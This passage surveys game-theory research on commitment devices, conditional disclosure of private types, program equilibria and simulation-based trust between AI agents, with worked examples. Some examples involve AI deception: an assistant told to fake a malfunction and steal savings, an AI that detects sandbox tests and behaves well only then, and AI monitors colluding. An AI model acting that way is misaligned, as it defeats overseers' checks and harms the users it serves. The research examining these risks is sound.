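- In the first round, cooperating and paying the deposit is worth 3 − 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 in total. Defecting is worth only 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9, because both players defect in the last round.

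The deposit costs each player 0.1 because the money comes back one round later. A slightly larger deposit would make cooperation strictly better in the last round as well.

The general theorem covers play that players could sustain in an infinitely repeated game, with some margin to spare, by threatening to return to a one-shot equilibrium. With deposits, they can sustain the same play in a finite game that is long enough. If each player pays a small amount d every round, the total deposit keeps growing with the length of the game, but its present cost never exceeds d/(1 − β). Collecting the money late costs even less. Two or three rounds are enough for most of the prisoner's dilemmas that Salizzoni and colleagues take from earlier research.

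The players do not have to commit to anything, because paying each deposit is in their interest. But the intermediary must observe what they do, keep the money safe and follow the refund rule. Salizzoni and colleagues acknowledge that this moves the need for commitment to the intermediary rather than removing it. They suggest that the intermediary could be a smart contract, a program that holds money and releases it under fixed conditions.

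They also assume that everyone knows the payoffs. In the favour game, an intermediary that kept 1 from a player's deposit for every refusal would make players with cost 1 willing to help. But it would also penalise honest refusals, and those penalties would waste half of the first best.

The loss disappears if the intermediary passes the money to the other player. A player with cost 1 helps, and a player with cost 5 refuses and pays 1, so each gives up 1. Each also receives either a favour worth 3 or a payment of 1, for an average of 2. Every player therefore expects a net payoff of 1, which is the first best. Salizzoni and colleagues leave open who receives forfeited deposits, which makes no difference in their setting because nobody forfeits one in equilibrium. The recipient matters a great deal in the favour game because honest players pay half the time.

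### Promises to pay the other player

Players can also do without an intermediary's deposits if they can make binding promises to pay each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each could promise to pay the other 1 for cooperating. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 4 − 1 = 3, the same as mutual cooperation, so neither player gains by defecting.

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, explain why such promises can also backfire, a problem that Jackson and Wilkie had found earlier. In one example, two drivers approach each other and each can swerve or go straight. Their combined payoff is highest when the first driver swerves and the second goes straight, which gives them 1 and 2. If only the second swerves, they get 2 and 0. The first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second goes straight. This makes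 swerving so expensive that the first driver is sure to go straight, so the second has to swerve. The first driver then gets 2 instead of 1 and pays nothing, while the total falls from 3 to 2.

Geffner and colleagues prevent this by limiting each player's promises to a fixed amount per round and holding the next round only if everyone agrees. Suppose a game's only equilibrium gives both players 0, but another outcome would give them 10 and −3. If the first player promises the second 1 in each of six rounds, payable only if that outcome occurs, the outcome gives them 4 and 3 instead. If anyone departs from the plan, the promises stop and the players return to the original equilibrium. This threat remains credible because a single round of promises is too small to destroy that equilibrium.

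Geffner and colleagues prove that players can reach the highest possible total payoff in this way, and divide it in any way that makes everyone better off than in the original equilibrium. That equilibrium must survive small changes in the payoffs, as most do. But the method requires everyone to know the payoffs. They leave private information as an open question and expect it to need a different approach.

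The favour game is an easy case. If each player promises to pay slightly more than 1 for a favour, the other helps when the cost is 1 and refuses when it is 5, and both get the first-best average payoff of 1. Neither player gains by offering less, since it would then receive no favours, or by offering enough to cover a cost of 5.

This works because the recipient always values a favour at 3. If that value were private too, each favour would be more like a sale in which the buyer and seller both keep their valuations secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem that bargaining of this kind cannot be both efficient and incentive compatible.

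Private information also makes the best commitment harder to compute. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who commits to both actions and payments before a follower acts. A computer can find the leader's best commitment quickly if neither player has private information, but the problem is NP-hard if the follower has some, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

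### What if the devices do not match?

Tennenholtz's program would defect against a program that behaved identically but contained one extra space. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that devices that look for particular counterparts, including Forges's, cannot cooperate with other devices that would make the same decisions. Peters and Szentes made a similar criticism in 2012. The problem is most serious when people design their programs separately, because there are usually many equilibria to aim for. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* points out that strategies from different equilibria typically fail to cooperate with each other.

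Private information gives players more ways to disagree. In the single-round favour game, the first player might prefer a rule under which it never helps alone, while the second helps alone with probability 2/3. Honesty is still a best reply for both, but the first player now expects 1 and the second only 1/3. If one player submits this rule and the other submits the equal rule, neither helps and both get 0.

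Kalai and colleagues reply that contracts have the same weakness and work anyway. A buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office could sign any of many contracts, and a sale takes place only if both sign the same one. They manage this by talking first, though nothing they say is binding. Talking does not settle which rule is fairest, but a convention could help. For side payments, Geffner and colleagues suggest a default such as an equal split. In the favour game, that default would support the rule that gives both players 0.75. The reply from Kalai and colleagues is weaker for programs whose designers have had no contact before the programs meet.

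Another possibility is to make the programs less strict. *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a program that cooperates with any program similar enough to itself. The programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* run their counterpart instead of reading its text. Less strict programs would cooperate with more partners, but in the favour game they would still have to rely on each player's unproven report of its cost, so 0.75 would remain the limit without payments or proof.

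## What changes when agents can prove their private information conditionally?

Without proof or payments, commitment gives the players at most 0.75 each on average in a single round of the favour game. If a player could prove its cost, for example by showing the other player its diary, it could no longer pass off a free evening as a busy one. But the diary may also contain things that the other player could use against it. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore let players disclose their types conditionally, so that a player proves its type only to players who have committed to respond in an agreed way.

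### Devices that can also disclose

In their model, each player learns its type and then submits a device, at the same time as the others. A device has two parts:

- The response function determines the player's action. It can depend on the other players' devices, on the types they have proved to this player, and on a random signal that everyone sees.
- The disclosure function determines, for each of the other players, whether to prove the player's type to them. It depends on the other players' devices.

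A player can withhold its type but can't prove a false one. The random signal lets the players carry out lotteries together.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs of this game are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. Forges's theorem also requires payoffs to be incentive compatible, so DiGiovanni and Clifton's result allows more outcomes, including efficient ones.

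The proof starts from a target plan, which gives everyone's actions for every combination of types, and a punishment for each player. Each player submits the device that the plan assigns to it, whatever its type, so the choice of device reveals nothing. The devices then work as follows:

1. Each device proves its owner's type to every player who submitted the assigned device, and to nobody else.
2. If all the devices are the assigned ones, everyone now knows all the types, and the devices carry out the target plan.
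3. If one player submitted something else, the others still prove their types to each other, but not to that player, and they punish it.

A player who submits a different device faces the punishment, so it can't expect more than its punishment payoff. Interim individual rationality means the target plan gives every type at least that much, so no type gains by deviating. The other players don't need to know the deviator's type, because the same punishment works against all of its types.

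The other players do need to hide their types from the deviator. The punishment payoff is what a player can get while it is unsure of the others' types. If the deviator learned those types, it might find a better reply, and the threat might then be too weak.

Conversely, every equilibrium must give each type at least what it could secure no matter how it is punished. If a plan gave some type less, a player of that type would submit a device that ignored the others and played its best action.

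The plan no longer has to be incentive compatible, because a player cannot get the treatment intended for another type. The other players carry out the plan only with players who have proved their true types. A player who dislikes what the plan gives its type can only submit a different device and accept the punishment.

### The first best in a single round

In the favour game, the target plan is the efficient rule of helping only when the cost is 1. The table shows a player's expected payoff if the other player follows the plan. The middle column applies only if players cannot prove their costs.

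| Actual cost | Follows the plan | Passes for the other type | Submits another device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | ½ × 3 = 1.5 | ½ × 3 − 5 = −3.5 | 0 |

When players can prove their costs, a player with cost 1 can no longer get 1.5 by lying, and it gets 0 if it doesn't follow the plan. Both types therefore follow the plan, and the average payoff is 1, the first best. This requires no payments or future rounds.

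The players still need to commit, and to do so before they disclose their costs. Suppose they proved their costs first, and one cost was 1 and the other 5. The player with cost 1 would lose 1 by following the plan, so it would not agree to be bound. The best agreement it would accept is a lottery in which it always helps and the other player helps with probability 1/3, which lets the player with cost 1 break even. The overall average payoff is then about 0.83. To reach 1, the players must commit while each still has a chance of receiving a favour without having to return it.

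### Why players often disclose anyway

Disclosure in the favour game does not have to be conditional. The players could commit to a rule that treats anyone who stays silent as having a cost of 1. A player with a cost of 5 would then want to prove it, and everyone would know that the silent players had a cost of 1.

Suppose sellers can prove the quality of their goods. The seller with the best goods does so, and buyers infer that every silent seller has something worse. The second-best seller then wants to prove its quality too, and so on, until only the worst has nothing to gain from proof. Economists call this unraveling, and Grossman and Milgrom each analysed it in 1981. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of their paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) cite a general result from Hagenbach and colleagues that full disclosure is certain if the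 types never form a cycle in which each would like to be mistaken for the next.

Unraveling can fail if others don't know whether a silent player has any proof to offer, or if proof is expensive. It can also fail because a player does not want others to learn all of its private information. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies agents dealing with a principal who sets the terms. If the principal learned an agent's type, it would offer just enough to stop the agent from walking away, so the agent may prefer to reveal only part of what it knows. In some equilibria, the agent is worse off than if it could not prove anything.

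DiGiovanni and Clifton take another example, an auction, from Kovenock and colleagues. Two firms bid for a good, and both pay their bids, whoever wins. Each firm privately knows what the good is worth to it, an amount s equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, and each bids s²/2 and expects a profit of s²/2. With conditional disclosure, the firms could prove their values and agree that the one with the higher value makes a tiny bid while the other bids nothing. A firm with a value of 0.8 would then expect a profit of almost 0.64 instead of 0.32. This agreement isn't incentive compatible, since the firm with the lower value would claim a higher one if it didn't have to prove it.

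### An inspection that exposes a weak point

DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and if country 2 refuses, they go to war. Country 2's army is either weak or strong, and only country 2 knows which. Country 2 is also vulnerable in one of two places. Country 1 could gain by attacking the vulnerable place but would lose more by attacking the other, so it does not attack while it has to guess. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also discover which place is vulnerable.

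Numbers make the paper's symbolic example easier to follow. Suppose the whole territory is worth 1 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, and country 1 thinks these two cases are equally likely. A weak country 2 therefore expects a payoff of 0.2 from war, and a strong one expects 0.6.

Country 1 can offer 0.6, which country 2 always accepts, and keep 0.4. It can also offer 0.2, which only a weak country 2 accepts. Country 1 then gets 0.8 if country 2 is weak and 0.2 from war if it is strong, or 0.5 on average. This is more than 0.4, so country 1 makes the low offer, and the countries fight whenever country 2 is strong. With these payoffs, country 1 makes the low offer as long as it puts the chance of a strong army below 2/3.

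A strong country 2 could invite inspectors in and would then receive an offer of 0.6. But country 1 would also attack the weak point. If that attack reduced country 2's payoff by 0.15, country 2 would end up with 0.45, which is worse than war. So country 2 refuses the inspection, even though both countries know that war is wasteful.

With conditional disclosure, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to leave the weak point alone and to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning. Country 2 then gets 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, 0.1 more than before in both cases, while country 1 still averages 0.5. Giving country 2 shares of 0.65 and 0.25 instead would leave both countries better off than before. Forges's devices could not support either division, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong.

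If country 2 could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, ordinary unraveling would be enough. A strong country would prove its strength, and country 1 would take silence as a sign of weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems may often be unable to prove one fact about themselves without revealing others. A system might have to share its source code or all the parameters of a neural network, and these could contain something others can exploit.

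Even the freedom to disclose selectively is not always enough to prevent fighting. In another of their examples, a village's warriors are camped on a mountain and are stronger the higher they camp. An attacker wants its paratroopers to land near the warriors, while the village wants them to land as high up as possible. The village reveals the warriors' position if they are camped high up, but keeps quiet if they are lower down, because the attacker's best guess is then a spot above their camp. Some of the resulting battles leave both sides worse off than a settlement would, but to settle, the village would have to prove how strong its warriors are, which would also reveal their position.

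### Disclosure to everyone

Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, had already studied contracts that depend on each other when players have private information. Their 2009 working paper of the same title gives the example of US states that exempt each other's residents from tax. A state might exempt residents of any state with a "reciprocal" law, but this defines a reciprocal law in terms of itself, which leads to an endless regress. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, note that Forges avoids this kind of regress by restricting which contracts players may choose.

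Peters and Szentes instead let players use any contract they can write in a formal language, and give each text a code number. A contract can include instructions for calculating its own number, but not the number itself, because adding it would change the text. The contract can then commit its player to cooperate if the other player's contract has the same number.

Without private information, these contracts support a folk theorem, but in general they support fewer outcomes than a central designer could. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that the contracts disclose their owners' types unconditionally, so a player who has to punish someone has already revealed its own type to them. This would do no harm in the favour game, because a player who will receive no favours can't use knowledge of the punisher's cost. In the territorial dispute, however, country 1 could refuse the agreement, learn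 the weak point anyway and attack it.

### A program that checks before it discloses

The devices in the theorem, like Forges's, cooperate only with exact counterparts. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a program that responds to what other programs do. It runs each of the other programs to check whether that program discloses its owner's type and what action it takes. If all of them disclose and play their part in the plan, DiGiovanni and Clifton's program does the same. Otherwise, it punishes.

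Each program runs the others, which run it in turn, so the process could continue forever. The solution extends an earlier program by Oesterheld, which sometimes cooperates without checking. At each level of nesting, the programs receive a random number between 0 and 1, and if it is below a small threshold ε, they disclose without checking first. Private information makes the process harder to stop, because a program can't carry out its part of the plan until it has the other agents' types. But the process is certain to end once the numbers at two successive levels are both below ε.

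All programs running at the same level must receive the same number. Calls multiply with each level, so if every call drew its own number, a great many draws would have to be low at once. The programs also must not have access to information about which level they are on. Otherwise, a program could behave well when another program simulates it and defect in the real game.

If every player submits this program, they carry out the target plan with certainty. But a player who submits a different program can sometimes take advantage of the unchecked disclosure and cooperation. The others punish such a player with probability at least (1 − ε)², so it can gain at most δ = ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where ū is the highest payoff in the game. The result is therefore only an approximate equilibrium. (This δ is a bound on the gain from cheating and has nothing to do with the trust limit.)

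A smaller ε makes cheating less profitable but also makes the programs run for longer. In the favour game, where the highest payoff is 3, the figures are these:

| ε | Most a player could gain by cheating | Average number of levels before two low draws in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 10,100 |
| 0.001 | 0.006 | about 1 million |

At ε = 0.1, the bound is higher than the 0.5 that a player with cost 1 expects from following the plan. At ε = 0.01, the bound is small, but with two players each call can trigger two more at the next level. The theorem guarantees that the programs will finish, but not that they will finish in a reasonable time. To be practical, they would need to reuse earlier results. DiGiovanni and Clifton also leave open how to build such a program with machine learning, though they think learned strategies could replace the parts they wrote by hand.

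### How much depends on the assumptions?

The most demanding assumption is that types are verifiable. A diary can show that someone is busy, but not how much they would mind giving up the evening. If a player's own report is the only evidence of its type, the player can't prove that type under any conditions, and the limit of 0.75 applies again.

Players must also agree on the odds. A player with cost 1 follows the plan in the favour game because it expects to receive 3 half the time. If it believed the chance of its partner having a low cost was below one third, it would expect to lose by taking part and would stay out. The theorem rules out such disagreements by assuming a common prior, meaning that everyone starts from the same probabilities.

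The players submit their devices simultaneously, so neither can dictate terms. Suppose instead that the first player could publicly commit to helping only two-thirds of the time when its cost is 1, and to helping only if the second player always helps when its own cost is 1. A second player with cost 1 would break even by accepting, and one with cost 5 would gain. On average, the first player would get 1.17 and the second 0.5. This outcome is also an equilibrium under the theorem when the players choose simultaneously. Because conditional disclosure allows more outcomes, the players' devices can also fail to match in more ways.

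In the favour game, the punishment is credible because a selfish player would refuse to help anyway. In the territorial dispute, country 2 may have to punish country 1 by going to war, which takes 0.1 from each country's payoff, so the device must also bind country 2 to the punishment. The shared random signal is a milder requirement. The favour game's target plan involves no lottery, and DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that players who do need one could use a natural source of randomness. However, their program always needs shared random numbers to stop running.

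Each player must also be able to read the others' commitments. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, argue that this is rarely realistic. One system may be able to question another without seeing its code, or may know only that both come from the same company. In their model, each program receives only a belief about which program the other player submitted. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more precise beliefs allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more of it when successful programs displaced less successful ones. Payoffs in that game are common knowledge, so the experiments do not test disclosure. Duclaux and colleagues regard the cooperation as a danger because they are concerned that AI systems meant to check each other could collude.

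Conditional disclosure can also fail if a player's type is in its code, because anyone who inspects the code to check the player's commitment may learn the type too. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the type and the commitment in separate modules. Alternatively, AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies read each other's code and report only what the devices decide. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the environment would delete everything inside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the transparency and commitment abilities that the model requires.

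### Inspecting and then forgetting

Deleting what a copy has learned is useful more generally. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study players who can commit to forgetting. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories. The player remembers taking it, and the other players see this happen. Formally, the player permanently loses the ability to distinguish between some situations it could previously tell apart.

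Schlegel and Sun's first application is a problem that Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. In their solution, the buyer pays an intermediary first and then inspects the information. If satisfied, the buyer keeps the information and the seller gets the money. Otherwise, the buyer takes the pill and gets a refund.

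They apply the same idea to war. Each country sends a general to inspect the other's forces, the two sides negotiate, and the generals then forget what they saw. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, country 1 would have to forget the weak point even if the countries reached a deal, since otherwise it could still attack.

Forgetting can't replace every commitment. In the favour game, a player with cost 1 may refuse to help, and forgetting the other player's cost does not commit that player to helping. An agent may also be able to infer something about what it forgot. A buyer who remembers taking the pill knows that the information was not worth its price, and a general who remembers that talks failed may be able to guess why.

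Forgetting does not always raise total welfare either. Schlegel and Sun describe a shopkeeper who meets the same customer on two days. The customer's value for the product is the same on both days and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A shopkeeper who remembers the customer charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. Many customers don't buy on the first day, to avoid the higher price, and the shopkeeper earns 0.45 in total on average. A shopkeeper who forgets charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average. But the customer's expected gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, so total welfare falls slightly, from 0.775 to 0.75.

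Software can come close to the effect of such a pill. Schlegel and Sun propose running AI agents in trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the computer's owner can't normally look into. The hardware can prove to outsiders which code is running, and that code can delete what it has learned if there is no deal. They cite a test on recent Nvidia chips in which this protection slowed language models by no more than 7 per cent. They also acknowledge that attackers have extracted secrets from such environments by observing the timing of operations or patterns of memory use. A party that obtained the information this way could keep it after the agent had deleted it.

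## When does simulating the other player create trust?

Conditional disclosure works only if players can commit in advance and read each other's commitments. A player who can run a copy of the other can instead rely on predicting what the other will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies the case in which only one player can simulate the other, and a fee for simulating is deducted from that player's payoff.

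### A check that costs money

In a simulation game, one player in an ordinary two-player game, the simulator, can give up c units of payoff to learn exactly what the other player will do and then choose its best reply. The other player knows how often to expect to be simulated, but not whether it has been simulated this time.

In their main example, a company called Bobble offers Alice an AI assistant to manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Bobble therefore shares some of the AI's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox, a closed test environment. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

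| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, there is no deal. Bobble would defect if Alice trusted it, so she walks out.

Simulation does not lead to certain cooperation either. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the 7 and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then do better by defecting. But if Alice simulated every time, Bobble would always cooperate and she would be wasting her money. In the equilibrium with a deal, both therefore randomise, and each chooses probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options:

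- **How often Bobble defects.** Compared with blind trust, a check helps Alice only when Bobble defects, and it then saves her 100. If Bobble defects with probability d, the check is worth 100d to her. She is indifferent when 100d = 7, so d = 7/100.
- **How often Alice simulates.** Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, whether or not Alice checks. By defecting, it gets 150 if she trusts blindly and 0 if she checks. It is indifferent when she trusts blindly with probability 25/150 = 1/6, so she simulates with probability 5/6.
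- **What Alice gains.** Blind trust gives her 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25. Simulating gives her 0.93 × 25 − 7, which is also 16.25.
- **What Bobble gains.** It expects 25, the same as from certain cooperation.

Both do better than the 0 they would get with no deal. Together they get 41.25 out of a possible 50. Of the missing 8.75, Alice spends 5.83 on simulation, and the other 2.92 is the profit they lose when she discovers a defection and walks out.

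### What the check is worth

Kovařík and colleagues define the value of information of simulation as the simulator's average payoff if it could choose its best reply to each action of the other player, minus the highest average payoff it can get from a reply chosen without knowing the action. In the equilibrium above, these payoffs are 0.93 × 25 = 23.25 and 16.25, so the value of information is 7.

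If the simulator checks only some of the time, the value of the information must equal the cost c. The simulator would always check if the information were worth more than c, and would never check if it were worth less.

This has an odd consequence when the cost changes:

| Cost of simulating | How often Bobble defects | How often Alice simulates | Alice expects | Bobble expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
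| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 | 6.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | At least 20% | Never | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the cost of simulation makes Bobble more honest, but it doesn't make Alice simulate more often. How often she simulates depends on Bobble's temptation to defect, which the simulation cost doesn't affect. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in every simulation game, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium can jump. Between these costs, the simulator's behaviour can stay the same while the simulated player's changes linearly with the cost.

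The equilibrium without a deal also survives. If Alice expects Bobble to defect every time, she has nothing to learn from a check and walks out without paying for one, so Bobble has no reason to change. Bobble could sometimes cooperate in this equilibrium, but if a check costs 7, it must defect at least 72 per cent of the time, or Alice would expect to gain by checking. In general, an equilibrium of the original game survives exactly when the cost of simulating, c, is at least the value of information in that equilibrium. Simulation therefore makes a better outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it unless someone subsidises the simulation. If Alice earned money by simulating, she would always do so, and Bobble would always cooperate.

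### Returning a favour

In a single round of the favour game, simulation by one player achieves nothing. A selfish simulator refuses to help whatever the other player is going to do, so the information is worth 0. The same is true in the prisoner's dilemma, where the simulator always does best by defecting. Simulation gives the simulator a reason to trust the other player, but it gives the other player no reason to trust the simulator. (If both can simulate, more is possible, but each copy may then have to run a copy of the other.)

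Simulation is more useful if the favours happen one after the other. Suppose the first player has a cost of 1 and decides whether to help. The second player sees this, draws its own cost, and decides whether to return the favour. Before any of this, the second player settles on a policy. The fair policy is to return the favour if its cost is 1, and the selfish policy is never to return it.

Under the fair policy, a favour gives the first player ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5 on average and the second 3 − ½ × 1 = 2.5. Under the selfish policy, the payoffs are −1 and 3. Without simulation, the second player would be selfish, so the first wouldn't help.

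Now suppose the first player can learn the second player's policy by giving up 0.1. In equilibrium, the second player is selfish with probability 0.1, and the first player simulates with probability 1/6. The first player expects 0.35 and the second expects 2.5, for a total of 2.85 out of a possible 3. The first player simulates much less often than Alice because being selfish can raise the second player's payoff only from 2.5 to 3.

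### Who gains from simulation?

Alice's problem and the returned favour are both what Kovařík and colleagues call generalised trust games. Suppose the simulated player could publicly commit to a single action before the simulator chose its best reply. A game is a generalised trust game if every equilibrium with this commitment is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game. In such a game, the only obstacle to a better outcome is that the simulator cannot trust the other player.

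In these games, if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, there is an equilibrium with simulation that is better for both players than anything they could reach without it. The proof also requires that when the simulator has several equally good replies, its choice among them makes no difference to the other player.

By contrast, in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can't make the simulator worse off or the simulated player better off. Suppose one player picks a number from 1 to 10 and the other tries to guess it. The guesser wins 1 from the picker if the guess is correct and loses 1 to the picker if it is wrong. Without simulation, the guesser loses 0.8 on average. If simulation costs 1, the guesser simulates every time and breaks even, while the picker loses 1 instead of winning 0.8.

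More surprisingly, simulation can help only the simulated player. In the next game, the simulator chooses the row, and its payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player chooses Left, which is better for it whatever the simulator does. The simulator replies with Down and gets 2, while the other player gets 1. When simulation is possible, there is another equilibrium, in which the other player chooses Right because simulation would reveal Left and lead the simulator to choose Down. If simulating carries no payoff penalty, the simulator then gets 1 and the other player gets 2. The simulator would therefore rather not have had the option to simulate, even though it doesn't have to use it.

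### What else does a copy reveal?

A copy of a player that is accurate enough to predict one decision may also predict others that the player needs to keep secret. Kovařík and colleagues describe a founder who invites a partner to join a start-up. If the partner accepts, both earn 100, and the partner puts its share in an account with a four-letter password. The founder can then try to guess the password. If the guess is correct, the founder gets 200 and the partner gets −10. If it is wrong, the founder goes to jail and gets −999.

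There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation the founder does not try to guess the right one, and both keep their 100. But a founder who can simulate the partner can learn the password and gain another 100 by stealing the money, which is worthwhile whenever simulation costs less than 100. The partner expects the theft and so usually rejects the deal. If simulation costs 7, for example, there is an equilibrium in which the partner accepts only 7 per cent of the time and the founder simulates with probability 10/11. The founder then averages 7 and the partner 0, so both would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use.

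The danger is similar to that in DiGiovanni and Clifton's territorial dispute, where inspectors assessing an army would also find its weak point. A binding promise not to use the password would solve the problem, but Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always chooses its best reply to what it learns. They see going beyond this assumption as worthwhile future research.

Simulation can expose a player's type in the same way. In the returned-favour example, the first player learned only the second player's policy. Suppose instead that the second player has already drawn its cost and the copy includes it. The simulation then shows whether the second player will return this particular favour. If the cost is 5, the first player would get nothing back, so it refuses to help, although helping would have added 2 to the total.

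When simulating takes 0.1 from the first player's payoff, that player now checks every time and expects ½ × (3 − 1) − 0.1 = 0.9. The second player's payoff falls from 2.5 to 1, and the total falls from 2.85 to 1.9. The players could avoid this loss by testing the copy with each possible cost and keeping the actual cost out of the copy. That would be easy if someone typed the cost in, but harder if it were part of the agent's memory or code.

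In some games, both players do best when simulation has an intermediate cost. In an example from the same paper, Alice can walk out or let Bob choose between two games. One is a guessing game in which Alice almost certainly loses 150 to Bob, but would win 150 from him if she could simulate him. The other is the start-up game, with Bob as the partner. Without simulation, Bob would choose the guessing game, so Alice walks out. If simulation is free, Bob loses either way, so he walks out.

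At a cost of 101, simulation is slightly too expensive to be worth buying just to steal 100, but it still protects Alice against the guessing game. In equilibrium, she simulates about a quarter of the time. Bob nearly always chooses the start-up, and they average almost 100 and about 75. (Kovařík and colleagues state that Bob chooses the guessing game once in 400 times, but their payoffs imply once in 200.)

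### When the simulated player can roll dice

The simulation discussed so far predicts even the result of a random choice. But a program can use a physical source of randomness that nobody can reproduce in a copy. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies simulation that reveals only the probabilities of a program's actions. If a program plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, an opponent who can predict each choice wins every time, but knowing only the probabilities gives no advantage.

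This change removes the benefit of simulation in a simple trust game. Alice can lend money to Bob, whose program acts for him. Cooperation gives each of them 20, while defection costs Alice 100 and gives Bob 100. Simulation costs 2. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that Alice simulates and finds that Bob's program cooperates with probability x. Trusting it gives her 20x − 100(1 − x), which is at least 0 if x is at least 5/6, or about 83 per cent.
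2. Bob therefore has no reason to submit a program that always cooperates. One that cooperates 83 per cent of the time still wins Alice's trust if she simulates it, and it earns Bob 33 on average instead of 20. It also does better if she trusts it blindly.
3. Against such a program, Alice breaks even before she pays for the simulation and loses 2 after paying. So she stops simulating, Bob no longer has any reason to cooperate, and Alice walks out.

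Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own. The proof assumes that the simulated player never picks a response when another would be better for both. In the returned favour, which is such a game, the second player could return only two-thirds of the favours that lower its payoff by 1. The first player would then gain nothing from helping, so it would have no reason to give up any payoff for a check.

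Simulation can help again if Alice has an option between full trust and none. Suppose she can keep her money somewhere safer but more highly taxed, and Bob's program can't detect whether she has done so. If she does, cooperation gives each of them 10, while defection costs her 25 and gives Bob 25.

Bob now loses by reducing his program's cooperation to 83 per cent. Below 75/85, or about 88 per cent, Alice's best reply after simulating changes from full to partial trust, which gives Bob a much lower payoff. If he stays at 88 per cent, Alice's expected payoff from trusting him is about 5.9, which is enough to make simulating worthwhile.

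In equilibrium, Bob submits this program 92 per cent of the time and one that always defects 8 per cent of the time. Alice simulates with probability 0.31 and otherwise trusts partially without checking. She averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2, whereas both get nothing if she walks out. The general result requires that full trust be valuable enough to the simulated player, and that some lower level of trust offer more gain per unit of possible loss than full trust does. In this game, the ratio is 10/25 for partial trust and 20/100 for full trust.

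Simulation still helps in a second class of games, which combine trust with coordination. The players must first choose the same project and then decide whether to trust each other. Simulation can make both better off if they prefer different projects and if the simulated player would lose enough from a breakdown of trust.

Unpredictable randomness also protects secrets. The partner in the start-up could generate the password at random, and simulation would then reveal only that every password is equally likely. As a result, in some games simulation makes both players better off only if it can't predict random choices.

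Every equilibrium of the original game, including those in which players randomise, now persists at any positive simulation cost. If Alice already expects Bob to use a certain program, she learns nothing new by running it. Paying her to simulate may not remove the bad equilibria either, because she could keep the money and check carelessly.

Unpredictable randomness also makes it harder to work out whether simulation would help. In the 2023 model, if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly and no two payoffs are equal, a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. Without these conditions, deciding whether simulation helps both players can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. Kovařík and colleagues show that with unpredictable randomness, the question is NP-hard in general. They leave open how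 hard it is to find a single equilibrium in which simulation takes place.

### Can the simulated agent tell?

All these results assume that the simulator runs the same agent it will later deal with. This assumption would fail if Bobble shared fake code, or changed the real code after Alice had checked it. The 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues also assumes that the AI either cannot tell whether it is in a simulation or cannot act on that knowledge.

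Suppose that Bobble's AI recognises the sandbox with probability r and cooperates when it does, but defects otherwise. Even if Alice simulates every time, this AI passes the check with probability r and then takes 150. Bobble therefore expects 150r, compared with 25 from honest cooperation. If r is above 1/6, simulation can't deter Bobble, however often Alice uses it.

Current language models can sometimes recognise tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that 12 models could distinguish records of evaluations from records of real use well above chance.

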